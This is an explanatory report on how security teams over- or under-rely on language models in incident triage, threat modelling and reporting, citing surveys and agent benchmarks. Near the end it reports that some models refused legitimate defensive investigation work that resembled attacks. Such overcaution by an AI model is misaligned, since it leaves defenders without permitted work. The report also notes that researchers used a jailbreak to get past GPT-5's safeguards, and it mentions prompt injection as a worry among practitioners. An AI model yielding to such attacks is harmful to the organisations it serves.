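# Over-reliance and under-reliance on language models in security incident response, threat modelling and reporting

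## What do security teams do, and what is too much or too little reliance?

Over-reliance on a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) means accepting output that is wrong or that needed a check. Under-reliance means rejecting, ignoring or needlessly redoing output that is right. Both errors now matter in computer security because security teams use language models for part of their work on attacks in progress, the design of new systems and written reports.

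The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems, judges alerts and responds to attacks. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from a non-profit research company in the United States, says that there are thousands of SOCs and that no two are organised in exactly the same way. Some firms buy the service from an outside provider, and many small businesses have no standing team. The workflow below is typical, but any given team will depart from it somewhere.

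### From a login to a report

In an invented case, an accounts clerk at a manufacturing firm works office hours from one city. At 3.14 on a Sunday morning, someone logs in to the clerk's account from another country, using the right password and a computer that has never connected to the firm.

At this stage the login is only an event. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, and gives a login attempt as an example. The login server records the account, time, network address, device and result in its log. That record goes to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from across the firm, converts them to a common format, compares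 them with detection rules and lets analysts search them. According to *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025), the rules rely mainly on signatures of known attacks, thresholds and correlations between logs. One rule might fire when a successful login from a new country follows a run of failed ones. The clerk's account shows that pattern, so the SIEM raises an alert, an automatic notice that some activity matches a suspicious pattern. The alert does not prove an attack, since the clerk may be on holiday with a new laptop and have had trouble remembering the password.

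Triage is the first judgement on an alert, when an analyst either closes it or escalates it for investigation. This is the job of tier 1, usually the most junior analysts. They might check the clerk's calendar for leave, look up the foreign address in a list of known attackers' machines, and search the SIEM for earlier logins from the same place. They cannot spend long on each alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes analysts in a large organisation facing tens of thousands of alerts a day, almost none of which correspond to a confirmed compromise. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) trace the overload to a conflict between broad rules, which teams write so that few attacks slip past, and a fixed number of analyst hours. Better rules can ease this conflict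 but probably not remove it. Analysts cope by skimming for high severity scores or suppressing whole classes of alert, so a careful intruder can go unnoticed among the alerts they skip.

Suppose that the tier 1 analyst finds no record of leave and escalates. A tier 2 analyst then investigates what happened, in what order, and on which machines. The clerk's mailbox has a new rule that forwards every message containing the word "invoice" to an outside address. On Friday the clerk had opened an email with a link to a fake login page. Two colleagues received the same email, and one of their accounts also shows a login from the foreign address. The team declares an incident, which Nelson and colleagues define as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that violates security policy. Searching the colleagues'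 accounts matters as much as investigating the clerk's. Nelson and colleagues warn that a team that skips this step, or does it superficially, may underestimate the incident and leave the attacker active elsewhere.

Containment stops the intrusion from spreading. Here the team disables both accounts, ends their open sessions and blocks the foreign address. A team that waits and watches first learns more about what the intruder wants, but gives the intruder more time to get it. The team then removes the forwarding rule, resets passwords and returns the accounts to their owners. If the intruder had reached the payment system, the case would probably have gone to tier 3, the most experienced analysts, who handle major incidents and hunt for intruders that the detection rules missed. Habibzadeh and colleagues count the SOC's manager as a fourth tier. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner,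 Jost and colleagues, 2026) also counts as SOC staff the engineers who maintain the detection rules and the red teamers who attack the firm's own defences to find blind spots.

Security teams write throughout this work. The tier 1 analyst leaves a note with the escalation, the investigator keeps a record of evidence and actions, and senior managers get updates. If customers' data leaked, the law may require a formal notice to them and to a regulator. When recovery ends, the team writes an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons. People use these documents after the authors have forgotten the details, so a wrong statement about how the intruder got in can lead the organisation to spend next year's budget on the wrong repairs.

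### Threat modelling

Incident response starts once something has happened. Threat modelling usually takes place earlier, when a team designs a system and tries to work out what can go wrong with it and what to do about it. A common way to organise the exercise, which the security engineer Adam Shostack popularised, is to ask four questions:

1. What is the team building or changing?
2. What could go wrong with it?
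3. How will the team deal with each of those problems?
4. Has the team done this well enough?

For example, the same firm might have a small expenses system. Employees upload receipts through a web page, a server stores each claim in a database, a manager approves it, and every Friday the server sends a list of payments to the bank. The team answers the opening question by drawing these parts and the data flows between them, then marking the trust boundaries, which are the points where data pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. The upload page and the link to the bank are two such points.

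To work out what can go wrong, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Its name is an acronym for six categories of threat, and the team checks the drawing for each one.

| Category | Meaning | Example in the expenses system | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as another user or system | An outsider logs in with a manager's stolen password | Require a second login factor |
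| Tampering | Someone changes data or code without permission | An employee raises the amount after approval | Lock approved claims |
| Repudiation | Someone denies an action and nobody can prove it | A manager denies having approved a claim | Keep a protected log of approvals |
| Information disclosure | Data reach someone with no right to them | A changed claim number in the web address opens a colleague's receipt | Check ownership at every request |
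| Denial of service | Legitimate users lose the service | Huge uploads fill the disk on payment day | Limit file sizes |
| Elevation of privilege | A user gains rights beyond their role | An employee reaches the approval page and approves their own claim | Check the user's role on the server |

The right-hand column lists answers to the question of what to do. A team can also drop the risky feature, pass the risk to someone else, such as an insurer, or accept it and record why. For the last question, the team checks whether the drawing matches the system as built, every threat has a response, and tests confirm that the responses work.

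STRIDE can help a team think of threats, but it can't be used to prove that a list is complete. For example, if an employee submits false receipts and a manager agrees to approve them, both use only the rights that the system gives them, and their scheme fits none of the six categories well. Errors in threat modelling are therefore harder to see than errors in triage. A team can, at least in principle, find out whether an alert was closed correctly, whereas a threat missing from a list may come to light years later or never.

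### Misuse, disuse and appropriate reliance

In a 1997 paper on automation in general, Parasuraman and Riley used *misuse* for over-relying on automation and *disuse* for neglecting or underusing it. Misuse leads people to monitor automation badly or to make biased decisions. The paper also used *abuse* for cases where designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on human performance, and leave the operator with whatever the machine does not do. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

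*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of over-reliance and one of under-reliance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits the controllers could have brought.

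Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish reliance on a language model, which is a behaviour, from trust in it, which is a feeling. The distinction matters in a SOC, where an analyst may distrust a model but still accept its verdict because forty more alerts are waiting. A questionnaire about trust would miss that over-reliance.

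Appropriate reliance means following the model where it is right and overriding it where it is wrong, which is harder than settling on a correct overall level of trust. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and specific when it differs between the automation's functions. Suppose a model judges nine alerts in ten correctly, but almost never fails on phishing emails and often fails on logs from a new cloud service. An analyst who trusts every verdict 90% has the right level of trust on average, but will check the phishing verdicts too much and the cloud verdicts too little.

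The clerk's login, which really was an attack, can illustrate all four combinations.

| | Analyst follows the model | Analyst overrides the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** (its verdict: malicious) | Appropriate reliance: the analyst escalates | Under-reliance: the analyst assumes a holiday and closes the alert |
| **Model wrong** (its verdict: harmless) | Over-reliance: the analyst closes the alert | Appropriate reliance: the analyst finds the forwarding rule and escalates |

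In this case, over-reliance and under-reliance both leave an intruder in the mailbox, so distrusting the model too much was no safer than trusting it too much. If the clerk had really been on holiday, either error could have led to a false alarm and a locked account.

The table simplifies by scoring only outcomes. It treats an analyst who accepts a correct verdict without checking it the same as one who checks it, although accepting an unchecked verdict on a serious matter is over-reliance even when the verdict is right. An analyst who redoes an hour of sound work and then agrees with the model has under-relied, but the table doesn't record the lost hour. Ibrahim and colleagues point out a further difficulty, which is that a language model's output can be partly correct. A summary of an investigation may contain nine true statements and one false one, and appropriate reliance then means accepting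 the nine and rejecting the one.

Over-reliance also takes two forms, depending on what the aid did. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on automated aids like those pilots use, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. People make an error of commission when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or even though that information contradicts it. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. Both can result from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself.

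In the login case, an analyst makes an error of commission by accepting the model's verdict of "harmless, employee travelling" and closing the alert without checking the calendar. The error is one of omission if the model's summary of the mailbox leaves out the forwarding rule and the analyst never looks for one. Omissions are probably harder to guard against, since the analyst has no particular statement to doubt. A language model can also be given bad advice. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) applies the same terms to models that read another security tool's output, as any model working from SIEM alerts does.

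### Recall, precision and the base rate

How far an analyst should follow a model depends on how often its verdicts are right. A single accuracy figure is a poor guide to that because of the base rate, the share of all cases that are malicious. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

At that base rate, 10 of every 100,000 alerts are malicious and 99,990 are harmless. A model that flags 9 of the 10 attacks and 1% of the harmless alerts would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

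- Recall is the share of real attacks that the model flags: 9 out of 10, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks: 9 out of 1,009, or about 0.9%.

With base rate *b*, recall *r* and a false-alarm rate *f* (the share of harmless alerts that the model flags), the general relation is

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, false alarms make up most of the denominator. Cutting *f* tenfold, to 0.1%, would still leave precision at only about 8%. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with formally stating that even a very accurate classifier produces an unacceptable number of false alarms when genuine attacks are rare. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy.

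Overall accuracy does not show the problem. The model in the example judges 99% of alerts correctly, but a program that closed every alert unread would score 99.99% without detecting any attacks.

Given the same numbers, experience with the model pushes analysts towards over-reliance on its verdicts of "harmless" and under-reliance on its warnings. Of the 98,991 alerts that the model labels harmless, 98,990 are harmless and one is an attack. An analyst who checks a few hundred of them will almost certainly find no error and may reasonably stop checking. Of the alerts that the model flags, more than 99% are false alarms, so an analyst who works through them learns to expect no attack.

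Whether such a model is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time and may lock a clerk out of an account for a morning. A missed attack leaves an intruder inside, doing harm that nobody knows in advance and that tends to grow until someone notices. If the team investigates all 1,009 flagged alerts, it accepts 1,000 false alarms to catch 9 attacks. On a simple count, this is worthwhile if one missed attack does more harm than about 111 false alarms. That seems likely for an intruder in the payment system and much less likely for a nuisance program on a spare laptop.

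The two errors also differ in how soon people discover them. The next person to look at a false alarm usually recognises it, but once an analyst has wrongly closed an alert, nobody may have a reason to reopen it. This is a good argument for setting tools to flag generously, but if they flag too much, analysts may stop reading the flags, including the correct ones. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they trace many of them to designers who set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate.

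## What work do security teams give to language models?

Security teams mostly use language models for reading and writing tasks, such as explaining an obscure command, tidying a report or drafting a script. They have been slower to let a model decide whether an alert is an attack, although surveys from 2026 suggest this is changing. One study recorded what analysts typed, but much of the evidence is what practitioners told interviewers, pollsters or each other. Practitioners may misremember their habits or leave out use that their employer forbids.

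### What analysts typed

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors and defends other firms' systems. Their security operations centres (SOCs) were in Ireland and Canada, according to CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency behind the analysis. The analysts volunteered for the trial, opened the model in a browser and chose when to use it.

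About 31% of the queries concerned commands, which are typed instructions to a computer and often appear in alerts. Typically, an analyst pasted in a command and asked what it did. Another 22% asked the model to write or edit text such as incident descriptions, and 11% concerned code, scripts and search patterns. Most exchanges were short, and three quarters of the 532 conversations that went beyond a single query ended after two or three.

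Only about 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues infer that most analysts wanted evidence and preferred to decide for themselves. That is plausible, but the researchers interviewed nobody, and the conditions of the trial could also explain the low figure. The analysts knew that the company was logging their queries. GPT-4 also had no access to eSentire's internal systems or the internet, and company rules forbade analysts to paste in confidential data. A model without access to the clerk's calendar or earlier logins has little basis for judging the clerk's login. The 4% may therefore reflect what the model could usefully answer in that trial more than a settled preference.

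The figure probably also understates the model's influence on verdicts. When an analyst asked what a command did, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps, so the analyst got part of a verdict without asking for one. Analysts may have over-relied on the model in such cases, but the study cannot show whether they did, because the researchers did not score the model's answers or the analysts' decisions.

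Use varied widely among the 45 analysts. One sent about 600 queries, while 34 were in a low-use group. Thirteen of those 34 stopped within two months. Nine of the thirteen had shown no sign of frustration, and one stopped after two wrong answers in a row. Two other analysts kept using the model for months after seeing apparent errors. The light users were not necessarily under-reliant, since someone who rarely meets an unfamiliar command may have had little to gain.

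### What practitioners report

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven were analysts, nine were engineers, three were red teamers and six were managers or security chiefs. All had used language models, and most worked in Europe. Each participant listed possible uses on a digital whiteboard and placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility. The researchers sorted the results into 15 uses in six groups.

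| Group | Main uses | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | Writing tools and detection rules | Good for a first draft, but models confuse products and do not know the customer's systems |
| Incident detection | Finding anomalies in logs, spotting phishing | Nobody had tried anomaly detection; one SOC was pleased with a tool for phishing emails that its spam filter had missed |
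| Incident analysis | Triage, malware analysis, searching for hidden intruders | Models help to write SIEM searches, with mixed results; triage suffers from generic answers |
| Incident response | Planning, taking action, reporting | Reporting is in production use; participants disagreed about automatic action |
| Communication | Summaries for executives and customers | In use, with modest benefits |
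| Knowledge | Summarising news of threats, explaining unfamiliar logs, training new staff | Almost all found the summaries helpful |

Participants rated reporting high on impact and feasibility. Analysts find it tedious, and the quality of their reports varies. One engineer, whose SOC was testing automated report text at the time of the interview, later told the researchers that it had gone into production.

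Participants considered incident analysis important but mostly not yet feasible. Their main complaint was that a general-purpose model lacks knowledge of the organisation. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. Participants thought triage could work if the model could compare each alert with past ones, but none of them had a tool that did this. Despite the general caution, at least one company, with more than 150,000 employees, already used a model to triage "impossible traveller" alerts. These fire when one account logs in from distant places within an implausibly short time, and the clerk's login might well have raised one.

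The table lists uses that practitioners have tried or imagined, but it gives little indication of how common each one is. The conference reviewers who accepted the paper warned that the table counts a use as based on experience if even one participant had tried it.

### Over-reliance as the leading worry

Thurner and colleagues then asked participants to rate five risks: hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), bias, model drift (a decline in performance as conditions change), data leakage and over-reliance. Over-reliance was rated highest in almost all the interviews, chiefly because participants expected it to cause missed attacks. The researchers acknowledge that naming the risks may have made them seem more pressing. Many participants also brought up a risk that was not on the list, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the model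 will read.

Participants blamed over-reliance on seven human factors:

- **Lack of expertise:** analysts who know less about a subject trust the model's suggestions more than senior colleagues do.
- **Familiarisation:** constant use weakens people's ability to check for themselves.
- **Normalisation:** as trust grows, people slide into accepting output without criticism.
- **Time pressure:** a busy analyst takes the model's answer as a shortcut.
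- **Burnout and fatigue:** tired people have less energy for critical thought.
- **Presentation bias:** a wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation.
- **Identification:** people feel less accountable for a decision they share with a machine.

These explanations came from practitioners, and the study did not test them. A few participants admitted that they do not always check the output themselves. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, but others thought models help junior staff most.

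Participants often recommended safeguards that they did not have. Nearly all of them mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents or records and passes them to the model along with the question, but only one used it. Several proposed fine-tuning (further training on security data), but nobody had done it, and participants acknowledged that they lacked the data or the expertise. They advised running models on the organisation's own servers to prevent leaks, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models in their security operations centres. One security chief said that employees forwarded data to private email accounts to put it into ChatGPT.

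Human review was the main safeguard that participants described as regular practice, but it is also the one that all seven factors would weaken. Many participants still wanted to adopt the models because they felt that competitors and attackers left them little choice.

Practitioners' online posts show a similar gap between the uses they discuss and those they have adopted. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 892 posts written between December 2022 and September 2025 on three Reddit cybersecurity forums. Of the 325 posts that mentioned a use, 43% discussed triage and incident response, more than any other use. Among posts about uses the writers had adopted, 28% concerned scripts and search queries, 26% reporting, and 18% triage and response.

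Nath and colleagues suggest that people first adopt models for tasks that they control and can easily check. Only five posts described fully autonomous handling. One came from a self-described security chief whose system rated an incident's severity, then isolated machines or disabled suspicious accounts without waiting for a person. The researchers could not verify anyone's job. Reddit users may also be keener on new technology than most of their colleagues, so the posts may overstate adoption.

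The query logs, interviews and posts all suggest that text, code and explanation are the everyday uses. This agreement is fairly convincing because the three sources have different weaknesses. They are less informative about current use, because the logs end in March 2024 and the posts in September 2025, and security companies have been promoting a different kind of tool since then.

### How many teams use agents?

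An agent is a language model that takes several steps with tools, such as searching logs or disabling an account. The most striking figures on agents come from Strike48, which sells a platform for them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Strike48 polled 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the United States for its report on the second half of 2026, and 74% said that they had deployed agents in their SOC. Far fewer let the agents act freely:

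- 30% allowed high or full autonomy.
- 23% let agents act within defined boundaries.
- 47% had people carry out the actions or approve them beforehand.

Strike48 compares the 74% with 36% in May, which would mean that adoption doubled within months, but some of the rise could come from the change of sample or wording. The May poll covered only 100 leaders, according to Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026). TechCentral describes the 36% as organisations with agents running in production, which may be a stricter test than having deployed them.

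Other companies that sell AI for security give figures hard to reconcile with this one. Dropzone AI, which sells agents that investigate alerts, found that 39% of respondents used AI in full production and 39% used it for autonomous investigations, according to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*. Kohgadai's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), written for Prophet Security, reports that 40% of 250 respondents used AI of any kind in their SOC and a further 56% were evaluating or piloting it. In *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), Darktrace reports that 77% of firms have generative AI among their security tools, but concedes that some respondents may be confusing one type of AI with another. That confusion could explain much of the difference between these figures.

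More independent surveys cover AI more broadly. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, surveyed 444 security staff and found that 79% used AI or machine learning tools. Of all respondents, 36% had made the tools part of a defined workflow and 43% used them outside one. The 79% includes older kinds of machine learning, so it does not measure use of language models or agents specifically. The SANS Institute, which published the survey, is a training company and does not sell agents, though it thanks sponsors for their support. A year earlier, the professional association ISC2 (2025) surveyed 436 security professionals and found that 30% had already integrated AI security tools.

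The Hacker News (2026) reports that use of agents grew by 118% in a year, based on results from SOC-CMM, a scheme for assessing how mature a SOC is. This supports the claim of rapid growth but doesn't show how common agents are, since a rise from 5% to 11% of SOCs would fit the figure about as well as a rise from 34% to 74%.

Agents are therefore probably spreading quickly, but it is much less certain that three quarters of SOCs have them. The figures on autonomy come only from Strike48, and Crowley has no comparable ones. The 30% is perhaps more likely to be too high than too low, because leaders interested in agents may be more willing to answer a poll about them, and each respondent decides what counts as "high" autonomy.

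In Crowley's 43% of SOCs, analysts use the tools without an agreed procedure, so how much they check may depend on who is on shift.

### From answering questions to closing alerts

An analyst using a chat assistant already has the alert open, chooses what to ask, and reads the answer before acting. Brett Candon of Dropzone AI told ITPro that human capacity limits such tools, since they work only while somebody is there to question them. Dropzone sells agents, but the point seems right. An agent can start on an alert as soon as it arrives, choose which evidence to collect and, if the team permits it, close the alert.

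In the clerk's case, an analyst using a chat assistant might paste in the login record, read that the pattern is consistent with travel, and still think to check whether the clerk was on leave. An agent might look up the foreign address, find no link to known attackers, and close the alert as travel by 3.15 on Sunday morning. Nobody would see that verdict unless they later reviewed closed alerts. One team in the Reddit study already handled noisy, low-impact alerts in roughly this way, and people saw only the outliers that the model passed on.

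In a poll of 534 leaders by the vendor Strike48, 42% said they were retraining tier 1 analysts to supervise AI agents. A supervisor may be responsible for hundreds of verdicts without having read the evidence for any of them. In a report by another vendor, Swimlane, 24% of analysts felt that AI had limited their ability to build skills.

Restricting what an agent can do removes only some of the danger. Candon recommends agents that can investigate but cannot change anything, which would stop an agent from wrongly locking the clerk's account. This restriction would not help if the team treated the agent's verdict of "harmless" as final. The analyst on duty might never have seen the alert, and the over-reliance would be in an earlier decision, probably a manager's, to let alerts of that kind close unread.

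## How reliable are models at triage and investigation?

Security teams can rely on models a good deal to gather and read evidence, but much less to make the final judgement on an alert. In published tests, the better models answer most questions about an intrusion correctly when pointed to the right records. They do worse when they have to find the records themselves, and they often miss activity that isn't covered by an alert. Newer models outperform most of those tested, so the scores below probably understate what a team could get today.

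### Closing an alert after a search

The test closest to tier 1 work is ALERT-BENCH, from *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. The researchers took recorded logs from a network under attack and replayed four days of them through a working SIEM, which raised alerts as it would in a SOC. Each investigation then had four steps:

1. An agent receives one alert and no other evidence.
2. It searches the SIEM, for example for other alerts from the same machine or events involving the same user.
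3. It closes or escalates the alert and gives its reasons.
4. Software compares the decision with a label that the agent could not see.

The sample contained 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, investigated all of them under each of five common methods:

- **Direct prompting:** the agent makes up to three searches and decides.
- **ReAct:** it makes up to five searches, choosing each one in the light of the last result.
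- **Self-consistency:** it runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict.
- **Self-refine:** it investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision.
- **Chain-of-verification:** it investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises.

Direct prompting, the simplest of the five methods, missed the fewest attack alerts (40.4%). Chain-of-verification missed the most (70.2%), although it processed more than six times as much text per alert.

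The investigation records show three recurring failures. One was treating an empty search as evidence of safety. Under ReAct, GPT-4.1 closed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned any records, but only 30.3% when at least one did. A search can come back empty even during an attack. In the clerk's case, a search for earlier logins from the foreign address might find nothing because the intruder had never used it before. The habit is hard to notice because it usually gives the right answer. Across the five methods, agents that had found nothing closed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attacks. Attacks are much rarer in a real SOC, so the habit would look even safer there.

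Self-review also introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones, while chain-of-verification corrected 25 and reversed 132. Self-refine mostly escalated alerts that the agent had been about to close, which raised false alarms from 8 to 65, whereas chain-of-verification mostly closed alerts that the agent had been about to escalate, which reduced the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of self-refine's 95 reversals, the agent had retrieved nothing new and was reinterpreting the same evidence. An analyst who asks a model whether it is sure, and trusts a changed answer, could easily end up with a worse decision.

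Finally, the agents did not require stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, even though a closed alert may never be looked at again. They ran about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. Under four of the five methods, fewer of those searches returned any results when the agent closed the alert.

### What a challenger and a judge add

The researchers designed a system called AIDA to counter these failures. It divides the investigation among four components:

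- **The Strategist**, a language model, chooses the searches and commits to a verdict, citing its evidence.
- **The Executor**, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and records every result, including the empty ones, in a ledger that no component can overwrite.
- **The Adversary**, a language model, sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps.
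- **The Judge**, also a language model, decides or orders another round. To close an alert it needs positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing.

In one harmless alert, an employee's account had logged in to email seven times in three minutes. The Strategist classified this as an attack, with a stated confidence of 95%. The Adversary objected that the ledger showed no failed logins and no outside address, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge closed the alert.

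On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Each investigation took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

The Challenger and the Judge probably contributed less to the fall in misses than the design suggests. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, but all 31 were false alarms, so it corrected no missed attacks. In a smaller comparison on 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks, the Strategist missed four attacks when it worked alone, and the complete system also missed four. The extra roles did raise precision from 91% to 98%, which saves analysts time.

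The most likely cause of the fall is the Strategist's instructions. They say that a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm, that the Strategist should try other searches when one finds nothing, and that a scan may leave no trace beyond the alert itself. Any team could write such instructions, but the researchers adjusted theirs using other alerts from the same recorded attack, so the instructions may suit that attack better than others.

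Researchers at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment also found that the procedure around a model strongly affects its results, according to Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*. Four models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, flagged none of the malicious cases when given only a summary of the logs. They flagged 93% on average when they could choose from a fixed menu of searches and request another round. GPT-5-mini caught every malicious case but marked every harmless one "uncertain", so an analyst would still have had to read them all. The study used a single attack scenario.

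### How far the ALERT-BENCH result carries

The mix of attacks in ALERT-BENCH was narrow. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from web scanning, in which an attacker's program requests many pages from a website to find hidden folders or weak points. Two detection rules raised all 220, and neither rule fired on anything harmless in the sample. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA, although nobody could have written that filter without already knowing which alerts were attacks.

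AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that did not come from web scanning. One of the four recorded the intruder gaining extra privileges on a machine, which most SOCs would care about far more than a scan. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate. In a second recorded scenario, with more varied attacks, AIDA missed only one of 20.

Attacks were also far more common in the sample than in practice. AIDA wrongly escalated about 1.2% of the harmless alerts. If its error rates stayed the same and attacks made up only 0.01% of alerts, as measured in one large SOC, AIDA would send analysts about 1,180 of every 100,000 alerts, and nine or ten of those would be attacks. Analysts would still have almost 99% fewer alerts to read, at a cost of about $11,000.

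AIDA's results also depended on which model it used. Of the five models tested that anyone can download, Qwen3.5 9B, a small one, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, of similar size, caught about 9% of the attacks. A team that replaces the model in a working system should therefore not rely on the old test results.

### Investigating a known intrusion

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested 11 models on the SIABench benchmark. In its triage tasks, the agent received each alert with a file of the relevant network traffic. Of 100 alerts, GPT-5 judged 98 correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 96. GPT-4.1 did much worse on ALERT-BENCH, so finding the evidence is probably harder than reading it, although the models and the attacks also differed.

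SIABench also has 25 full investigations taken from platforms that train junior analysts. Each has a series of questions, such as whether anyone scanned the network and from which address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered an average of 82% of the questions in each investigation correctly, but it got every answer right in only 8 of the 25. GPT-5 averaged 81% and got every answer right in 5.

Small error rates add up over a long investigation. A case has about nine questions, and an agent with an independent 82% chance on each would answer all of them correctly in only 17% of cases. In practice the errors are correlated, because an agent that fails to extract a malicious document from the network traffic will also fail on every later question about that document.

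The newer models' failures were also harder to notice. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions and answered 19% wrongly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up on fewer than 2% and answered 11% wrongly. When an agent gives up, the analyst can see that work remains, but a wrong answer looks much like a right one. Better models may therefore fail less often, but a larger share of their failures may be easy to miss.

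Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecRespond*, set a task closer to full incident response. They attacked ten cloud machines and gave agents a frozen copy of each disk, with the alerts and scan results from a security product. The alerts covered only 30–40% of the attacker's actions. The agents had to report on the intrusion and the machine's weaknesses, and write a repair plan. Three language models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints that security experts had written.

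Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 23 models with 72.4%, the average of its 79.0% for finding problems and 65.7% for planning repairs. It was also one of the three graders, but that probably made little difference, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was a grader too and finished near the bottom. No model found and repaired every problem on any machine.

All 23 models scored lower at planning repairs than at finding problems, with GPT-5.5 falling from 70.7% to 36.0%. A typical plan correctly stopped the malicious program and deleted its file, but left out later steps, such as replacing stolen passwords, blocking the attacker's outgoing connections or checking that the business service still worked. A similarly incomplete plan for the clerk's account would reset the password but leave the forwarding rule in place.

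The models also tended to investigate only what the alerts pointed to. On average they scored 75% for detecting malicious files, programs and addresses, but 59% for persistence mechanisms, the changes that let an attacker return after a restart or a clean-up. A report that correctly describes four such changes may omit a fifth, and a reader who relies on it may then overlook the fifth too, an error of omission. Still, a conventional scanner scored 2% on persistence, against 68% for Claude Opus 4.7, so a team that refused to use a model here would probably miss more.

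Some models also refuse legitimate defensive work because it resembles an attack. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no report on one of the ten machines, the one infected by a self-spreading program, so its average covers only the other nine. Jajodia and colleagues needed a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) to get GPT-5 through all their cases, and few SOCs would want to depend on one during an incident.

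### Hunting without an alert

Models get the least help in threat hunting, which is usually a tier 3 job. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave agents a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records without any hints. The agents had to write their own searches and flag the exact time of each malicious event. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average.

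To pass, a model had to find at least 50% of the malicious events in every category of attacker behaviour, which the researchers consider the minimum for unsupervised work. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 50% in 5 of 13 categories, and the other four models did not reach it in any. This standard is severe, since one intrusion can leave many records and an analyst may need only a few of them to raise the alarm. But if an agent misses most of the events, its findings cannot support a claim that a network is clean.

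The amount of guidance seems to affect the result considerably. In a larger run of the benchmark, the agents received a briefing on the threat, but none of the 11 models passed, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 46% in this run. The set-up differed too much for a direct comparison with the 3.8%.

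One of the benchmark's creators, Ambuj Kumar, runs Simbian, a company that sells AI for security operations. SecurityBrief quotes Simbian's claim that models reach 95% accuracy in its customers' environments once it adds further structure around them. Simbian therefore benefits when models fail without that structure, which is a reason to want an independent repeat of the benchmark, though the failure fits the other evidence.

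More recent models score well on guided investigations. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. The questions came from a public competition run by Splunk, which makes a widely used SIEM. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 91.4% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%.

These scores probably overstate the agents' ability. On 23 of the 31 questions, the agents received the findings of earlier questions. They also received a hint after each wrong answer. The competition data have been public since 2017, and some models could answer many of the questions without searching, presumably because the answers were in their training data.

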